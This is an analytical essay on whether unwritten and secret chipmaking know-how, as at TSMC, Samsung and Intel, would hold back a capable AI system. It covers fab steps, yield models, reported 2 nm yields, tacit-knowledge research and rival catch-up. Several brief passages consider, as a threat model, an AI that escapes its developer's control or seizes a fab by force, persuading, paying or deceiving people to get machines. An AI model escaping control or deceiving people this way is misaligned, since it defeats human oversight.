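# Whether secret chip-manufacturing know-how would hold back a capable AI system

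## What chipmakers know and keep secret

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon carrying up to billions of transistors, the electrical switches that computers use to calculate and store data. Factories called fabs build chips layer by layer on silicon wafers, which are discs 300 mm across in modern plants. Three companies compete to make the most advanced processors: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. TSMC is well ahead of the other two. It is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other companies design. According to TSMC's *Operational Highlights*, it made 11,895 different products for 528 customers in 2023, using 288 distinct process technologies. Customers such as Apple and Nvidia own the product designs, while TSMC owns the process technologies. It publishes part of what it knows about them in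 patents and keeps the rest secret.

The chip industry names each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, after a nominal size such as "2 nm". The number once described a distance on the transistor but no longer measures any one feature. Jon Y, who runs the Asianometry video channel, calls it a marketing term in Hear This Idea's *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. The leading edge is the newest node or two in volume production. Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that TSMC started volume production of its 2 nm node, N2, in the last quarter of 2025 and scheduled two derivatives, N2P and A16, for the second half of 2026.

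A newcomer with enough money to build such a fab would still have to know how to run it. The question is whether that knowledge would still be a bottleneck for a newcomer with a "capable AI", meaning a system that can do the desk work of process engineers at least as well as the best of them. This work includes reading documents, planning experiments and interpreting measurements. The system would not necessarily have robots, so people might still have to load the wafers and repair the machines.

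### A wafer's way through the fab

A wafer goes through the same few kinds of operation repeatedly. First, a deposition machine lays down a thin film of insulator, metal or silicon. The fab then uses lithography to print a pattern. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive resist, projects the pattern onto it from a mask, and washes away either the exposed or the unexposed resist. Fabs print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV lithography machines. Finally, an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist leaves it bare, usually with a plasma, an electrically charged gas.

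At some stages the fab also implants atoms of boron or phosphorus in the silicon to set its electrical properties, then heats the wafer briefly to activate those atoms and repair the damage implanting did to the crystal. SFA Oxford, a consultancy, notes in its guide to the process that even small errors in the implanted dose can spoil the transistors. Between operations the fab cleans and measures the wafer. It then adds the next film and pattern, first for the transistors and later for the many layers of wiring above them.

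Counts of the steps in chipmaking differ by a factor of about ten. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), by Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, describes hundreds of specialised steps, nearly half of which use plasmas. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (June 2026) gives a figure of "some 5,000 steps". Neither source explains what it counts as a step, and including every clean, measurement and transfer would give a higher number. EUV exposures are a small part of either total. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* puts them at about 30 to 35 per wafer for the 3 nm node.

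Processing a wafer from start to finish takes months. TSMC has tracked its speed in days per mask layer. Around the time of the 16 nm node, Cadence, which sells chip-design software, reported that TSMC was aiming for one day per layer and had reached 0.6. Processing has since become slower because chips have more layers and some are harder to make. SemiAnalysis put the total at about three months for the 5 nm node and considerably longer for 3 nm. At 2 nm, 120 days is typical (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, promises 50 days, and 15 for urgent lots, by processing wafers one at a time at every step instead of in batches. It plans mass production for 2027, so those times are still unproven at volume.

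Wafers spend some of those 120 days waiting. Those that one machine treats in a batch of 25, for example, have to queue for a lithography tool that takes them one at a time. Whatever the cause of the delay, engineers who change an early step may not see the effect on a finished chip for four months. This determines how quickly they can complete a learning cycle, in which they run wafers, find a fault and correct the process.

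### Four layers of knowledge

A chipmaker's manufacturing knowledge falls into four layers, which differ in how much is written down and who holds it.

| Layer | What it covers | Normally written down? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device design | Shape, dimensions and materials of the transistors and wiring | Yes | Chipmaker; its largest customers know part |
| Process recipe | Settings for each step: machine, gases, temperature, pressure, time | Yes, though often without the reasons for them | Chipmaker; equipment makers and materials suppliers for their own products |
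| Process integration | Order of the steps and their fit with one another | In part | Chipmaker, almost alone |
| Daily practice | Keeping machines in condition, recognising and tracing faults | Logs and procedures yes, judgement much less | Chipmaker's engineers and technicians; equipment makers' service staff |

Device design is the easiest layer to describe. Anyone can read in Jacobs that the N2 transistor is gate-all-around, meaning that the gate, the electrode that turns the current on and off, completely surrounds a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets. The exact dimensions and materials are harder to learn, and TSMC does not work on those alone either. Jon Y told Hear This Idea that the biggest customers help to specify a new node. Its first version can be close to a custom process for Apple, and TSMC generalises it for other customers after about a year.

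A recipe turns such a design into instructions for machines. For a plasma etch, it sets the pressure, the electrical power, the flow of each reactive gas and the temperature of the wafer. Kanarik and colleagues report that engineers typically settle on a recipe after testing about a hundred combinations out of potentially many trillions, at more than $1,000 per experiment. To study how engineers search, the team simulated a single etching step, which drills a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide, and had engineers compete to reach a target shape at the lowest cost. Senior engineers, with more than seven years of experience, needed roughly half as much money as juniors to make the same progress. Each group had only three people, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that senior engineers know something about searching that a recipe doesn't record. The recipe gives only the final settings,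 which are little help in finding new ones when the next generation of chips needs a different hole.

Suppliers also hold some of the recipe knowledge. Lam Research, which makes no chips for sale, calibrated the experiment's simulator with existing data and keeps it proprietary, so it has a working model of a step that chipmakers use. A photoresist supplier knows the formula, while the chipmaker knows how the resist behaves in its own process, and neither necessarily tells the other everything.

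Process integration is the work of making hundreds or thousands of steps succeed together, when a change that helps one step can create new requirements for others. As transistors shrink, for example, the metal contact beside the gate has less room, and a slight misalignment makes it touch the gate and short-circuit the transistor. WikiChip's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* describes TSMC's solution at 3 nm, a self-aligned contact in which a hard insulating cap protects the gate. The cap lets the printing step tolerate more misalignment, but it has to be deposited and shaped, and every later etch has to leave it intact.

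Some manufacturing problems appear only when chips are made in volume. IBM adopted SiLK, an insulator spread on the wafer as a liquid to separate the wires, but ran into problems with it and had to go back to depositing its insulator from gas. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, mentions this case alongside another in which apparent success in research was followed by problems in volume manufacturing. TSMC has had a milder version of the problem. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, announced an improved version of the 3 nm node for one year after the original. In remarks quoted by SemiAnalysis, he stressed its better manufacturing window, which is the range of settings within which a step still works. So even TSMC, which had every document about its own process, expected to take another year to widen that window.

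Documents alone are not enough to run a chip factory from day to day. Deposits build up on the walls of an etching chamber, parts wear, and two machines of the same model start to behave differently. Engineers have to decide when to clean, which odd readings matter and which of a thousand earlier steps caused a defect. Jonathan Goldberg, a technology consultant, attributes TSMC's advantage largely to this kind of experience. He argues that rivals can buy the same equipment, but that there is no manual for making the most advanced chips, and TSMC's engineers have probably seen a new product's faults before because they process more wafers than anyone else. Chinese firms cannot buy all the same equipment, because export controls keep EUV machines out of China. Experience is a plausible explanation for TSMC's lead over Intel and Samsung, which do have the machines, although Goldberg does not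 measure how much of the gap it explains.

Some of this practice is recorded outside people's heads, and the share grows each year. Tom's Hardware reports from TSMC's 2026 symposium that the company now uses AI to judge the condition of chambers and decide when to clean them, and that it text-mines its tool logs. When software makes such judgements from sensor readings, at least some record of them is stored on disk. TSMC also claims that AI-assisted comparison of machine parameters cut the time needed to bring a new tool into volume production by more than 20%, but it has not published a baseline for that figure.

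### Unwritten, unsayable and withheld

People in the industry often call this undocumented know-how tacit knowledge. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who observed that people know more than they can tell. The usual example is a cyclist who can balance without being able to explain how, as recounted in Chicago Reference's summary of *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, a later book by the sociologist Harry Collins. Collins thought that Polanyi's term covered several different things. Both the book and *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his article replying to reviewers, distinguish three kinds: relational, somatic and collective. The fab examples used below to illustrate them are not his.

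Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken "for no deep reason". People may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that the listener needs to be told. For example, a certain etching chamber might always cut slightly too deep on the first wafers after a clean, so everybody on the shift runs a few dummy wafers first. An engineer at another site who copied the recipe would get bad wafers, which a one-sentence warning would have prevented.

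Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. A technician who reassembles a vacuum chamber can feel whether a seal has seated evenly, but a written procedure is poor at conveying that feel. Collins thinks that somatic knowledge, like relational knowledge, can in principle be explained. A force sensor might check the seal without a sense of touch.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and its way of life, and individuals draw on it by taking part in that life. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of Collins's book, compares his picture to a brain, with the members of a society linked as neurons are. One possible example in a fab is the shared sense of when a small drift in a measurement justifies stopping the line. That depends on the product, the customer, what the neighbouring departments can absorb and what happened last time, and it changes as they do. Collins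 gives a similar example from baking, where a machine can do much of the master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. He holds that nobody can spell out collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", but adds that some future genius might.

These kinds normally occur together, and they feel alike to a learner because they all require spending time with someone who knows. Collins began by studying scientists in the 1970s who were learning to build a new type of laser. Much later, he concluded that a lot of their knowledge that had looked deeply tacit was relational. If the same is true in fabs, much of the "tacit" knowledge there is merely unwritten, or is written down but kept secret.

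TSMC's own records suggest that it keeps a great deal of its know-how secret. Since 2013 its employees have entered their innovations in an internal register of trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because outsiders do not have it, and the law protects it as long as the owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. In Reuters' *TSMC to market system to manage trade secrets, its lawyer says* (2025), TSMC's associate general counsel, Fortune Hsieh, said that the register had passed 610,000 entries by the end of July 2025 and that the entries, which the company encrypts, cover technologies and know-how. By 2026 TSMC put the total at 670,000. For comparison, it had filed about 104,000 patent applications by the end of 2024. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites the Taiwanese newspaper *Liberty Times* as explaining that TSMC depends mainly on secrecy because patents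 last 20 years but require it to disclose its inventions.

The number of entries is a poor guide to their quality, since an entry may be a major advance or a small adjustment. TSMC has given its internal award for outstanding trade secrets to only 3,858 of them. The company also has reasons to register freely, since a Taipei lawyer told Reuters that an inventory makes it easier to present evidence in a dispute. Nobody outside TSMC can tell whether someone who read the whole register could run a fab, but it does show that the company's employees have put a very large amount of know-how into words.

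Expansion also pushes TSMC to record what its engineers know. The company runs its largest fabs through a central system, the Super Manufacturing Platform, which it credits with consistent quality and faster learning about yield. Tom's Hardware describes standard recipes, tool configurations and measurements across sites, though it says some of the details are educated guesses. For engineers in Kaohsiung to apply a correction found by their colleagues in Hsinchu, someone has to express it in a form that can be passed between sites.

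### Why small differences matter

Slightly wrong knowledge does far more harm in chipmaking than in most manufacturing. If a product needs 1,000 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability 0.999, and a single failure ruins the product, then only 37% of products survive (0.999^1000). At 0.9999 per step, 90% survive. With 5,000 steps, the higher of the two counts above, 0.9999 per step leaves only 61%, and a 90% survival rate would take about 0.99998. These figures are illustrations, not fab data, and real steps are not independent. But they show why an error too small to notice in one step can decide whether a factory makes money.

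Engineers usually express the result as yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The simplest model treats chip-killing defects as specks that fall at random on the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then catches A × D defects on average, and the probability that it catches none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield. The chip's area sits in the exponent, so large chips suffer most. The following values are again illustrations:

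| Defects per cm² (D) | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

A maker of small phone chips could tolerate the worse process for a while, but it would be ruinous for a maker of large AI chips. Suppose a wafer has room for 70 chips of 8 cm² and costs $20,000, about the price SemiAnalysis was hearing for 3 nm wafers in 2021. The better process would yield about 31 working chips per wafer, at about $640 each, while the worse one would yield barely more than one, at over $15,000. Real yields would be higher, because defects tend to cluster and because designers of large chips include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, but the worse process would still make large chips much more expensive. Large chips are also becoming more common: Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expects shipments of chips larger than 5 cm² to grow sixfold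 between 2022 and 2026.

The two processes in the table could share the same transistor design and nearly the same recipes. The gap between 0.1 and 0.5 defects would come mostly from integration and daily practice, the layers that chipmakers document least. So "knowing how to make" an advanced chip can mean knowing how to produce a few that work or knowing how to produce them at a price customers will pay, and the second takes much more knowledge.

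### Three obstacles, and for whom

Secrecy, tacit knowledge and a lack of machines can each stop someone from making leading-edge chips. Knowledge is secret if it exists in a form an expert could use but its holder withholds it. It is tacit if the holder has never put it into words, or could not do so even for a willing pupil. Collins's relational category includes both kept secrets and things nobody thought to mention, so from here on kept secrets count as secrecy and only the unwritten remainder counts as tacit knowledge. Machines here include the fab around them and the people who tend them. Even an engineer who had memorised every recipe in Hsinchu could not print a 2 nm chip without access to an EUV scanner.

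Secrecy, tacit knowledge and a lack of machines would hold back a capable AI to different degrees depending on whom it works for. If it works for the company that owns the know-how, secrecy mostly stops being an obstacle. TSMC, which also has the machines, already uses an in-house language model to rank the entries in its trade-secret register and suggest improvements. A rival such as Intel or Samsung owns EUV scanners and employs experienced engineers, but it has no right to TSMC's secrets. A state can spend without expecting a profit, can send spies, and might accept yields that would bankrupt a company, but it may be unable to buy the scanners at any price. An AI that had escaped its developer's control and worked for no one would have no cleanroom, no account with ASML and no technicians unless it could persuade, pay or deceive people who had them.

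## The view that unwritten know-how is a lasting barrier

Intel and Samsung own EUV scanners, employ thousands of experienced engineers and spend billions of dollars a year on research. Yet by most accounts, their most advanced processes have produced a smaller share of working chips than TSMC's. Some writers conclude that tacit knowledge is the deciding factor in chipmaking, and that even a very intelligent AI system would need it.

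### The argument and its authors

In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, the technology analyst Dan Wang divides technology into tools, explicit instructions and "process knowledge", or experience that is hard to write down. He compares these to a kitchen's pans, its recipes and the cook's skill, and says a novice with a good kitchen and a very detailed recipe will probably not produce a great dish. Chips are his main industrial example. He argues that any firm with enough capital can buy the tools, but that someone with detailed instructions who has never made a chip "is likely to make a mess".

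Wang also thinks that process knowledge decays without use, and that workers' experience is lost when their factories close. He admires the caretakers of Japan's Ise shrine, who have torn down and rebuilt the wooden building every 20 years for 1,200 years so that each generation learns the work from the last. In a passage from his later book *Breakneck*, quoted by Econlib, he writes that process knowledge exists in people's heads and in "the pattern of their relationships to other technical workers". If he is right, a rival who hired one brilliant engineer would get only part of that knowledge.

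In *Chip War* (2022), a history of the industry, Chris Miller describes how the Soviet Union obtained American chips in the 1960s and ordered its engineers to copy them exactly. Miller thinks this policy kept the Soviet industry behind. Engineers could not learn how a chip was made by examining it, and American firms had often not written the method down. The economist Diane Coyle, in a review that The Good Men Project quotes, found in the book "lots of great examples of the difficulty of copying advanced chip technology". But Soviet plants also lacked good machines and pure materials, so it is hard to tell how much the missing know-how held them back.

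John Naughton, a *Guardian* columnist, reached a similar conclusion from TSMC's move into Arizona. According to the summary of his article in Developsense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News* (2023), documentation alone did not work very well, and engineers needed to be in the same place and watch how others solved problems.

In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng applies the argument to artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and predicts that it would depend on human chipmakers for at least 10 to 20 years, partly for their machines and partly for knowledge that "exists nowhere in any database". The essay's examples are a morning shift that corrects for a machine running slightly hotter than its specification, without ever writing this down, and an expert who senses that something is wrong with a run of wafers. dnhkng argues that an AI that seized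 a fab by force would lose this knowledge, because surveillance cannot capture an expert's reasoning and unwilling people will not explain it.

Together these writers make an argument in four steps:

1. Rivals with money, expert staff and the same ASML machines still trail TSMC in yield.
2. The difference must therefore lie in knowledge that they cannot buy.
3. Thousands of people hold that knowledge between them and keep it alive by practising it.
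4. An intelligence without the practice therefore lacks the knowledge.

Some of the examples are not tacit knowledge. The essay's list of unrecorded knowledge includes the timing, temperature and chemical concentration of each deposition step, and Wang's list includes the electric current for different stages of the process. Chipmakers write down these recipe settings and keep them secret. The hot machine is a better example, but that knowledge is only relational in Collins's sense, and a temperature sensor might already have logged the heat. The expert's unease is the best candidate for knowledge that its owner could not put into words.

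### How large the yield gap is

Chipmakers rarely publish yields for their newest nodes, and "yield" has several meanings. Functional yield is the share of chips that pass basic electrical and functional tests. Parametric yield counts only those that also meet their speed and power targets, so it is lower. The difference matters for Samsung, whose first 2 nm phone processor used more power than its Qualcomm rival in some tests, according to 鲍 in *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*.

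The most authoritative recent yield figure is Intel's, for its 2 nm-class node, 18A. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference in November 2026 that the yield had been "horrible" when he took over in March 2025 and had since reached 70%. He did not say which kind of yield he meant, though Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* assumes he meant functional yield. LaPedus's *Who Is Leading The 2nm Process Race?* reports the best earlier figure, an analyst's estimate from mid-2025.

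The available yield figures for TSMC and Samsung are mostly leaks. TrendForce's *Samsung 2nm Yields Reportedly at ~55%, Below Mass Production Threshold* (2026) relays what unnamed sources told the Korean newspaper *Busan Ilbo* about both companies. Borecraft's *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren’t running the same race anymore* takes its TSMC range from third-party coverage and presents it as only directional. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* gives a range for Samsung without explaining its basis. By September 2026, press claims about Samsung's yield differed by 20 percentage points. 鲍 gave the lowest figure, 조 (2026), in *퀄컴-삼성 '2나노' 수주 막판 불발…수율 높였지만 '가격'서 엇갈렸다*, gave one in the middle, and CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026) gave the highest.

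| Node | Date | Reported yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | April 2026 | 60–70% | Unnamed sources, via TrendForce |
| Samsung SF2 | April 2026 | Mid-50s; about 40% after back-end processing | Unnamed sources, via TrendForce |
| Samsung SF2 | July 2026 | 50–60% | TechInsights, method not stated |
| Samsung SF2 | September 2026 | Nearly 60% | Industry insiders, via 鲍 |
| Samsung SF2 | September 2026 | About 70% | Some industry estimates, via 조 |
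| Samsung SF2 | September 2026 | About 80% | Unspecified factory data, via CNews |
| Intel 18A | Mid-2025 | 55%, up from 50% a quarter earlier | One analyst, via LaPedus |
| Intel 18A | November 2026 | 70% | Intel's chief executive, via Tom's Hardware |

Sources disagree even about past yields. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Starts Exynos 2600 Mass Production, Yield Estimated to Reach 50%* (2025) reports that Samsung's yield rose from about 30% in the first quarter of 2025 to an estimated 50% by September. SamMobile (2026) puts the yield at only around 20% in the second half of that year.

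Two equally good processes could also have different yields because their chips differ in size. If defects fall at random, a process that yields 70% working chips at 1 cm² yields only 49% (0.7²) at 2 cm². The leaks seldom mention chip size, so a lower reported yield may only be due to a larger chip.

If the April figures for TSMC and Samsung describe chips of the same size, the gap is commercially serious. Solving the yield formula for defect density gives D = −ln(Y)/A. On a 1 cm² chip, Samsung's 55% yield would mean 0.60 defects per square centimetre, and TSMC's 60–70% would mean 0.51 to 0.36. On an AI chip of 8 cm², TSMC would then get two to seven times as many working chips from each wafer. By the same formula, Intel's rise from 55% to 70% would mean that its defect density fell by about 40% in about 16 months. Part of that gain may have come from greater consistency, since *Intel 18A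 wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a July report that Intel had solved a problem with yields varying between wafers.

Samsung probably still trails TSMC, but it is less certain that Intel does. The 70% yield Tan gives for Intel matches the top of the range reported for TSMC seven months earlier, and TSMC has presumably improved since. The gap also looks smaller than on previous nodes. For 3 nm in 2025, dnhkng puts TSMC's yield above 90% and Samsung's around 50%, though these figures are as hard to verify as the rest.

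Intel and Samsung also did not reach the market later than TSMC. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had 2 nm devices on sale in the first quarter of 2026, and forecasts TSMC's first for the third quarter. These dates somewhat overstate their lead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*, Intel began on development lines in Oregon, whereas TSMC began at two volume fabs, and Samsung's SF2 is arguably a renamed 3 nm process.

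### Other explanations for the gap

Scale may explain much of TSMC's advantage. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 72.5% of the world foundry market against Samsung's 5.9%, as 조 reports from TrendForce's figures. Goldberg credits TSMC's experience to its volume, and that experience brings more volume, because better yields attract more customers. The same cycle has worked against Samsung. Construction of its Texas fab stalled through 2024 and into 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* cites contemporary reports that blamed both a lack of committed customers and poor yields. 조 also reports that analysts attribute Samsung's failure to win Qualcomm's latest 2 nm order partly to disagreement over price.

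If volume produces the know-how, a state could buy it indirectly by running wafers that no customer wants and learning from them. 鲍 puts TSMC's price for a 2 nm wafer at roughly $30,000, so running 10,000 a month for a year would cost $3.6 billion at that price. A newcomer's own costs might be quite different, but a large state that already has a fab could afford that sum. Samsung's Texas fab will soon provide some evidence on whether volume produces the know-how. CNews expects it to begin volume production for Tesla in 2027, with capacity for up to 50,000 wafers a month. If Samsung mainly lacks volume, its yields should move towards TSMC's as production there increases.

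Volume cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a statistical study of the industry, found that yields improve through deliberate efforts to raise them rather than as a by-product of output. Yields therefore depend partly on how well a company organises its experiments and whether managers give engineers the time and equipment to follow up faults. The study also gives Wang some support, because it found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the site and is lost when the company transfers the process.

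Intel's recovery suggests that management can matter a good deal. The company had decades of experience both when it fell behind and when it recovered. Wang's essay credited American process knowledge with keeping the United States in the lead in semiconductors, but TSMC then overtook Intel. Under a new chief executive, Tan, 18A yields went from "horrible" to 70% in 20 months. Tan has an interest in dating the improvement from his own arrival, and LaPedus's analyst already put the yield at about 50% within months of it. Even so, Intel's process knowledge evidently did not determine how well the company performed.

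Better yield has not yet made Intel's foundry profitable. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, reports that manufacturing costs are falling but work on programmes for outside customers is unfinished. Yield is therefore only part of TSMC's lead, and market share is a poor measure of how much more TSMC knows.

All three companies have made chips for decades, so the differences between them may be weak evidence about how a newcomer with no experience would do. A defender of the tacit-knowledge view can fairly reply that Intel recovered quickly because its engineers were already experts.

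### Lasers and bombs

The best evidence about people who start without experience comes from outside the chip industry. The classic study is Harry Collins's paper *The TEA Set* (1974), which looked at several British laboratories that tried to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. Collins interviewed the British scientists and found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, even with blueprints. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built a working laser. Talking to an intermediary who had not built one was not enough, and contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

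One of the obstacles was that the lead connecting a capacitor to an electrode had to be short. Early builders did not realise that its length mattered, so they could not warn anyone about it. A visitor who copied the layout of a working laser could get the length right without knowing that it mattered. Fabs may contain many such details, which no document mentions because nobody has noticed them.

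But the length of a wire is easy to write down once somebody has noticed that it matters, which fits Collins's later view that much of the laser builders' knowledge was tacit for no deep reason. An AI system with records of many working and failed lasers might have spotted the pattern. With only the published papers, it would have had to reason from the physics of the circuit or build lasers until one worked.

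Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the bolder claim in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that the world could, in a limited sense, "uninvent" the bomb. Designers at the American weapons laboratories told them in interviews that they relied on judgement as well as on physics and computer codes. The codes simplified reality, and designers learned how far to trust them by designing weapons and seeing the test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that this judgement could disappear if testing stopped and the experienced designers retired without successors. The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted new weapons would have to reinvent part of the skill.

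If fabs are similar, a war that scattered TSMC's engineers could destroy much of the company's ability to make chips, even if every recipe survived. An AI that took over TSMC's computers would then have the company's written knowledge but not the people who knew how to use it.

The history of nuclear weapons also shows that newcomers can acquire such skill. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Two of these programmes began with unusually good information. Soviet spies had obtained a description of the American design, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that produced it. Both programmes still took longer than Los Alamos had, which suggests that the information did not replace experience. It isn't possible to say how much of the extra time was due to inexperience, because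 the new programmes also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which are problems of machines and materials.

A fab has a harder task than a weapons laboratory in one respect, since it must perform thousands of steps correctly day after day at an acceptable cost. But it also gets far more feedback, which gives engineers who begin with poor judgement many more chances to correct it. The United States has carried out just over 1,000 nuclear tests, while a large fab processes tens of thousands of wafers a month and can measure each of them many times.

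### How long an AI would lack the knowledge

An AI with no experience of a fab would start without much of what TSMC's engineers know. The four-step argument supports this fairly well, but it does not show that the AI would lack this knowledge for long. For that claim, dnhkng relies mainly on Samsung, which has been trying to match TSMC since 2018 or 2019 without closing the gap. But TSMC kept improving throughout that time, which made catching up harder than reaching TSMC's earlier level. Samsung's 2 nm chips already power phones, and an AI that wanted working chips and did not have to compete with TSMC on price could accept Samsung's yields or worse.

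The essay's figure of 10 to 20 years also combines several obstacles, including the time needed to build a new fab and the difficulty of reproducing ASML's machines. dnhkng does not estimate how much of the delay would remain if the AI had the machines but not the know-how.

A later part of the essay supports the opposite view. It argues that AI could succeed where Soviet central planners failed, because modern systems "automate tacit knowledge through pattern recognition at scale". It cites Amazon and Walmart, which use such systems to manage stock across thousands of products and places without interviewing every shopkeeper. If software can use warehouse records to learn what a warehouse manager knows, it might use a fab's sensor logs and images of defects to learn some of what a process engineer knows.

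A defender of the essay could reply that an AI needs access to those records and people willing to act on its advice, which a hostile system might not get. That is a good reason to expect trouble for an AI that seizes a fab by force, but a much weaker one for an AI that works for TSMC, because the company can give it the logs and let it question the engineers. A rival such as Intel could do the same with its own data, though not with TSMC's.

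An AI system that learns from factory logs might still not learn judgements that staff make together, such as when to stop the line, because the logs may not record the conversations behind them. But a chipmaker could test the AI on judgements that concern only the wafers. It could give the AI and its best engineers the same measurements, ask both to predict which runs will fail, and compare their predictions with the finished chips.

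## The view that the know-how can be rediscovered

TSMC's engineers learned to make 2 nm chips by running wafers, measuring them and changing the process. Silicon, gases and light behave the same way in anyone else's fab, so a company with similar machines could find a working process through its own experiments, without seeing TSMC's recipes. On this view, TSMC's know-how gives it a head start, and an AI system that could do the work of thousands of process engineers might shorten that head start considerably.

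People who hold this view can accept that much of the know-how is tacit. Even engineers who cannot explain their judgement had to acquire it, and the first to do so had only wafers and machines to learn from.

### What a second discoverer is spared

A rival doesn't have to find TSMC's own recipe. Several combinations of pressure, power and gas may etch a good enough hole, and since two machines of the same model can behave differently, TSMC's exact settings might not be the best ones elsewhere. Other industries offer some evidence that there is usually more than one way to get a result. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research executives in 130 lines of business. Asked what limits the value of patents on new processes, the executives gave the highest score, 5.49 out of 7, to competitors' ability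 to legally "invent around" the patents.

A follower also knows that the goal is reachable, which matters more than it may seem. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a new kind of transistor can be manufactured at all, and that if it can, each year of work has a 20% chance of success. After eight failed years, the chance that the idea is sound has dropped to about 14%:

(0.5 × 0.8^8) / (0.5 × 0.8^8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.14

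Another year of work would then have less than a 3% chance of success, and a sensible manager would probably close the project. A team that has seen a rival sell such a chip knows the idea is sound, so its chance is still 20% a year and it has good reason to carry on. The numbers are invented, but the effect is real wherever pioneers have to decide when to give up. Followers can also learn from failures. IBM's trouble with the insulator SiLK, for example, gave other chipmakers a reason to be wary of it.

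This kind of knowledge helps most with device design, where there are a few large choices to make, and much less with recipes and integration. TSMC's yield shows that suitable settings exist for all the steps of its process, but not what they are.

### The same transistor at three companies

The history of the transistor is the obvious test, because the three leading chipmakers have twice moved to the same new design within a few years of one another. In older transistors the gate lay on top of a flat channel, and as the transistors shrank, more current leaked through when they were switched off. The FinFET reduces this leakage by raising the channel into a thin fin, so the gate covers it on three sides. Intel put the first FinFET processors on sale in 2012, and Samsung and TSMC began volume production of FinFET chips in 2015. Samsung introduced the next design, gate-all-around, in 2022.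 TSMC followed in late 2025, and Intel's version was on sale by early 2026.

These dates don't show three independent inventions. Researchers at Hitachi in Japan described a fin-shaped transistor in 1989, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea and published it around 2000. Chenming Hu, who led the Berkeley group, then spent three years as TSMC's chief technology officer. Gate-all-around also came partly from shared research. IBM presented a version with stacked silicon sheets in 2017, which it had developed with Samsung and GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker. The companies also buy machines from the same suppliers and hire each other's engineers. TSMC accused a former research executive of taking its secrets to Samsung.

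The gap of about three years also does not measure how long it takes to rediscover a design, because TSMC's researchers were publishing work on fin-shaped transistors in the early 2000s, long before Intel sold any. All three companies took more than ten years to get from the Berkeley papers to volume production.

The better evidence for rediscovery comes from the know-how that the companies did not publish. An engineer who knows the shape of a fin still has to work out how to etch billions of them evenly and keep them intact through the hundreds of steps that follow. Intel, Samsung and TSMC each solved those problems largely on their own. GlobalFoundries had fabs, experienced staff and money, but in 2014 it gave up its own 14 nm process and licensed Samsung's.

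Samsung's lead in gate-all-around also shows that a newer transistor design does not ensure a high yield. Three years after Samsung shipped its first gate-all-around chips, its 3 nm yield was still far below that of TSMC, which was using the older FinFET design, according to dnhkng's figures. Rivals can evidently rediscover enough to make an advanced chip work, but it is less clear that they can rediscover enough to make it cheaply.

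### How fast rivals catch up in other industries

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms in many industries, which found that information leaks quickly. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a product or process within 12 to 18 months, and details of how the new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

Putting such information to use takes longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study based on citations, found that technology took 4.8 years to spread from one firm to another, compared with 3.3 years for scientific findings. These are the most common delays before one firm cites another's work, but a firm may use an idea without citing it, or cite an idea it is unable to use.

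Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a 1981 study in which he and his colleagues collected data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitators had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitation for the other 14. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. But the cost varied widely, and for about half of the products it was either below 40% or above 90% of the cost of the original innovation.

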